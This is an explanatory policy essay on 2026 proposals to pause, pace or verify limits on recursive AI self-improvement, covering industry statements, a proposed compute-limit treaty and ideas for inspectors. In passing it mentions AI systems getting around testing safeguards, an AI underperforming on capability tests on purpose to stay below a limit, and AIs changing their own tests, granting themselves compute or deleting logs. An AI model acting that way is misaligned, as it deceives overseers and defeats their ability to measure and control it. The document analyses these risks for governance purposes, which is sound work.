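OpenAI's own account from September is narrower than the headline. It describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which is one stage of training. OpenAI paused because of the Hugging Face break-in, not because a model had crossed a self-improvement threshold.

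OpenAI may also have skipped an important precaution. In *Import AI 468*, Jack Clark relays Mowshowitz's reading that OpenAI then kept training the same model, when it could have gone back to a version from before the attack. Clark, a co-founder of OpenAI's direct competitor Anthropic, says he has no inside knowledge and urges OpenAI to explain what it did.

### What people asked for in 2026

News coverage made several of the year's appeals sound stronger than they were. In June, Anthropic said the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work on the most advanced AI. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was "urging an industrywide pause". Anthropic also said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Nobody can yet verify such a slowdown, so Anthropic was offering research and meetings for the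 time being.

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support international work on the technical and political tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. Notebookcheck's article describes the statement correctly, but its headline, *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*, wrongly presents it as a request for a slowdown.

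*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list made that day, lists 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. The number had passed 1,300 by the time Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, wrote about the statement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Mowshowitz quotes an estimate that about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed by the first evening, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google. He notes that SpaceX, which owns xAI, was conspicuously missing.

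Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the statement's wording played down the danger. He wrote that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapsing, someone would close it immediately, and its engineers wouldn't begin a statement by saying it could lead to much better commutes. The mild wording probably helped attract so many signatures, but it also makes it hard to tell from them how many employees want a slowdown now.

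OpenAI's chief scientist went further in September, writing in *An Alien Mind* that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue responsibly scaling "at maximum speed for much longer" (Pachocki, 2026). He said he expected and hoped for "voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace until shared safety bars are established". The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, omits "for much longer", so his warning about the near future reads as a claim that labs should already have slowed down.

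In the same essay, Pachocki says OpenAI is steering its research towards recursive self-improvement because he believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. But he says greatly accelerating the research isn't necessarily what researchers should collectively do. He wants company policies such as OpenAI's to become "widely mandated safety bars for continued development", enforced by auditors, government agencies or international bodies.

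Two weeks later, a group of national leaders published an appeal organised by Finland's president and Norway's prime minister. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) warns that rapid AI development poses serious risks "if not appropriately managed", and points to AI systems that have got around testing safeguards. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission wanted mandatory testing and possibly an international oversight body. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that they also wanted shared incident reporting. These measures don't include a slowdown, though they could make a later one easier.

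The Future of Life Institute replied that the leaders should do more. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) repeated a demand by the UN's human rights chief that countries press companies to "immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement" until researchers have made it safe. Brakel also wanted governments to invest in hardware that could verify a future agreement between the United States and China, and not to shield AI companies from liability. This was the only one of these appeals to call for immediate limits on self-improvement. Brakel didn't specify which uses of AI in research would count as self-improvement. If every use did, companies would have to stop most of their current work.

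### Proposals for setting the pace

Chan and colleagues want governments to start by finding out what is happening inside the companies. They propose standard reports on three subjects:

- **How likely an intelligence explosion is.** Companies would report how they divide their spending between human researchers, computing power for experiments, and computing power for AI researchers. Economists could use this to make better estimates of r, the returns to research effort.
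- **Whether one has begun.** Useful signs would include the share of research contributions that AI produces and how quickly algorithms become more efficient.
- **How well people are in control.** Companies would describe how they supervise AI used for research, how they decide to use it more widely, and what has gone wrong.

Outside evaluators could also test a model before its developer used it internally, or work permanently inside the company, as US Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors do at power plants. Either approach would address an important weakness in rules that apply only when a company releases a product, since a self-improving AI could do a great deal before its release.

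A second group of proposals would limit the pace of self-improvement. A government could require adequate monitoring before a company expanded its automated research, or limit how much an AI's capabilities may increase within a given period. Data centres could prepare ways to pause particular research jobs without switching everything off. The riskiest systems might have to run on computers with no outside connection.

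AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified level of capability are developed in a given jurisdiction. Such a limit requires a way to measure capability. If regulators used a fixed test suite to set the level, a company could game the tests by making its AI do worse on them, and so stay below the limit.

The Institute for Progress has published 23 ideas for the US government. Clark lists their seven categories: transparency, government expertise, a strategy for managing the risks, verification technology, resilience, extending America's lead in AI, and preparing for international cooperation. The last two could conflict. A longer lead might give the United States more time to be careful, but a rival that saw it pursuing one could have less reason to slow down. The ideas also include moving some computing power and talent from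 building new models to running and applying existing ones, which could slow self-improvement without banning it.

In 2024, a group of Western and Chinese scientists proposed that no AI should improve itself or other AIs without explicit human approval and help. This would rule out an unrestricted self-improver while still allowing people to use AI in their research. However, *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) says it is unclear what counts as approval. If an AI proposed 1,000 changes in an eight-hour day, one person approving them all would have about 29 seconds for each.

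### A treaty to postpone superintelligence

The most restrictive detailed proposal comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want the United States and China to lead a coalition that would stop AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades. People could keep using existing AI. The rules for training new models would depend on how many calculations the training took:

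| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |

These limits are low. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 calculations, four times the maximum.

To enforce the limits, the coalition would track new chips from the factory and look for existing ones through company records, electricity use, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would have physical access to the chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant ways to monitor them remotely.

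A limit on training isn't enough if algorithms keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of calculations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. After four years, a training run of about 1.2 × 10^22 calculations, barely above the level that needs no approval, would achieve what takes 10^24 today. They would therefore also ban research that advances general AI. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, so governments could monitor it through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. Approved training runs could use only methods on an agreed list.

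The research ban matters even more for self-rewriting agents. The Darwin Gödel Machine didn't train its language model, so a limit on training would not have affected it.

Scher and colleagues think their plan would have been technically sufficient when they wrote it, but warn that delay could weaken it. They say that once AI can substantially automate AI development, governments will have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones. That would be much more intrusive. Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's model research and development, so governments may have to control both from the start.

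### What could an inspector check?

Governments could probably count the chips in a large data centre and estimate how much electricity they use. With access to the machines, inspectors might also be able to tell whether the chips were training a model or running one. But that wouldn't distinguish an AI doing research from one answering customers' questions, since both are models being run. Inspectors would have to look at what the AI was working on, which could expose trade secrets and private conversations.

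Even that wouldn't reveal the AI's top-level goal, because AIs with very different goals may improve themselves in much the same way.

An inspector might do better to check who controls the process. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI says that people "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". An inspector could ask for the records of those decisions and see whether people had ever refused a proposal. The inspector could also check whether the AI has permission to change its own tests, give itself more chips or delete its logs. Only an unrestricted self-improver, not an ordinary research assistant, would need such permissions.

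These checks would work only where inspectors had access, and a company could show them a well-run project while hiding another. Anthropic says training runs are much easier to conceal than missile silos and use general-purpose equipment. It cites the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as evidence that rivals can verify an agreement, but adds that such verification systems took decades to build. A pause would also need rules for what starts it, what ends it and who decides. A small group might evade both the checks and a pause, since it could probably run a self-rewriting agent on fewer than 16 chips.

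### The case against limits

One objection is that governments would abuse the power to pause AI research. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed system could let a government slow down every company except its favourite. One OpenAI employee who signed the July statement pointed out that companies might break competition law by agreeing to slow down together.

Scher and colleagues accept that monitoring chips and researchers could help an authoritarian government, but reply that a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave one to ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in the world. This is a serious danger, but it depends on someone building such a system, whereas the surveillance would begin with the treaty. The treaty would therefore need strict limits, from the start, on what inspectors may record.

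Limits would also delay benefits. An intelligence explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades. Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for quickly training much more intelligent models is that people will need them to defend against other AI. Such models could, for example, secure important computer systems before attackers with similar models broke in.

Anthropic's experience partly supports Pachocki. In its first weeks, a programme that used Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software found more than 10,000 serious ones. The main difficulty then became fixing them quickly enough. A more intelligent model might help with that too, but people could make many of the repairs with existing models while development slowed. Pachocki also warns against using defence as an excuse for recklessness.

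Many critics doubt that rivals would comply. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who called a slowdown "literally impossible" and said Elon Musk would never agree to one. Giansiracusa also doubted Anthropic's sincerity. The company had confidentially filed to go public only days before it called for the option to pause.

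Scher and colleagues, who advocate a treaty, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but didn't enforce the agreement elsewhere, others might catch up in a couple of years. Anthropic says that a pause by one laboratory would mainly change who was ahead.

These objections are much weaker against a narrow ban on unrestricted self-improvers. Such a ban would delay few benefits, because AI with a purpose set by people can produce the cures and defences they want. Companies would give up little by agreeing, since no leading developer says it is building an unrestricted self-improver. A rival that broke the ban would gain an AI it couldn't direct. Governments could write the ban as a requirement that people outside the AI system control its tests, computing power and off switch. Large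 companies could show inspectors that they complied. Reckless groups with a few rented servers are the most likely to try building an unrestricted self-improver, and they would be much harder to find.
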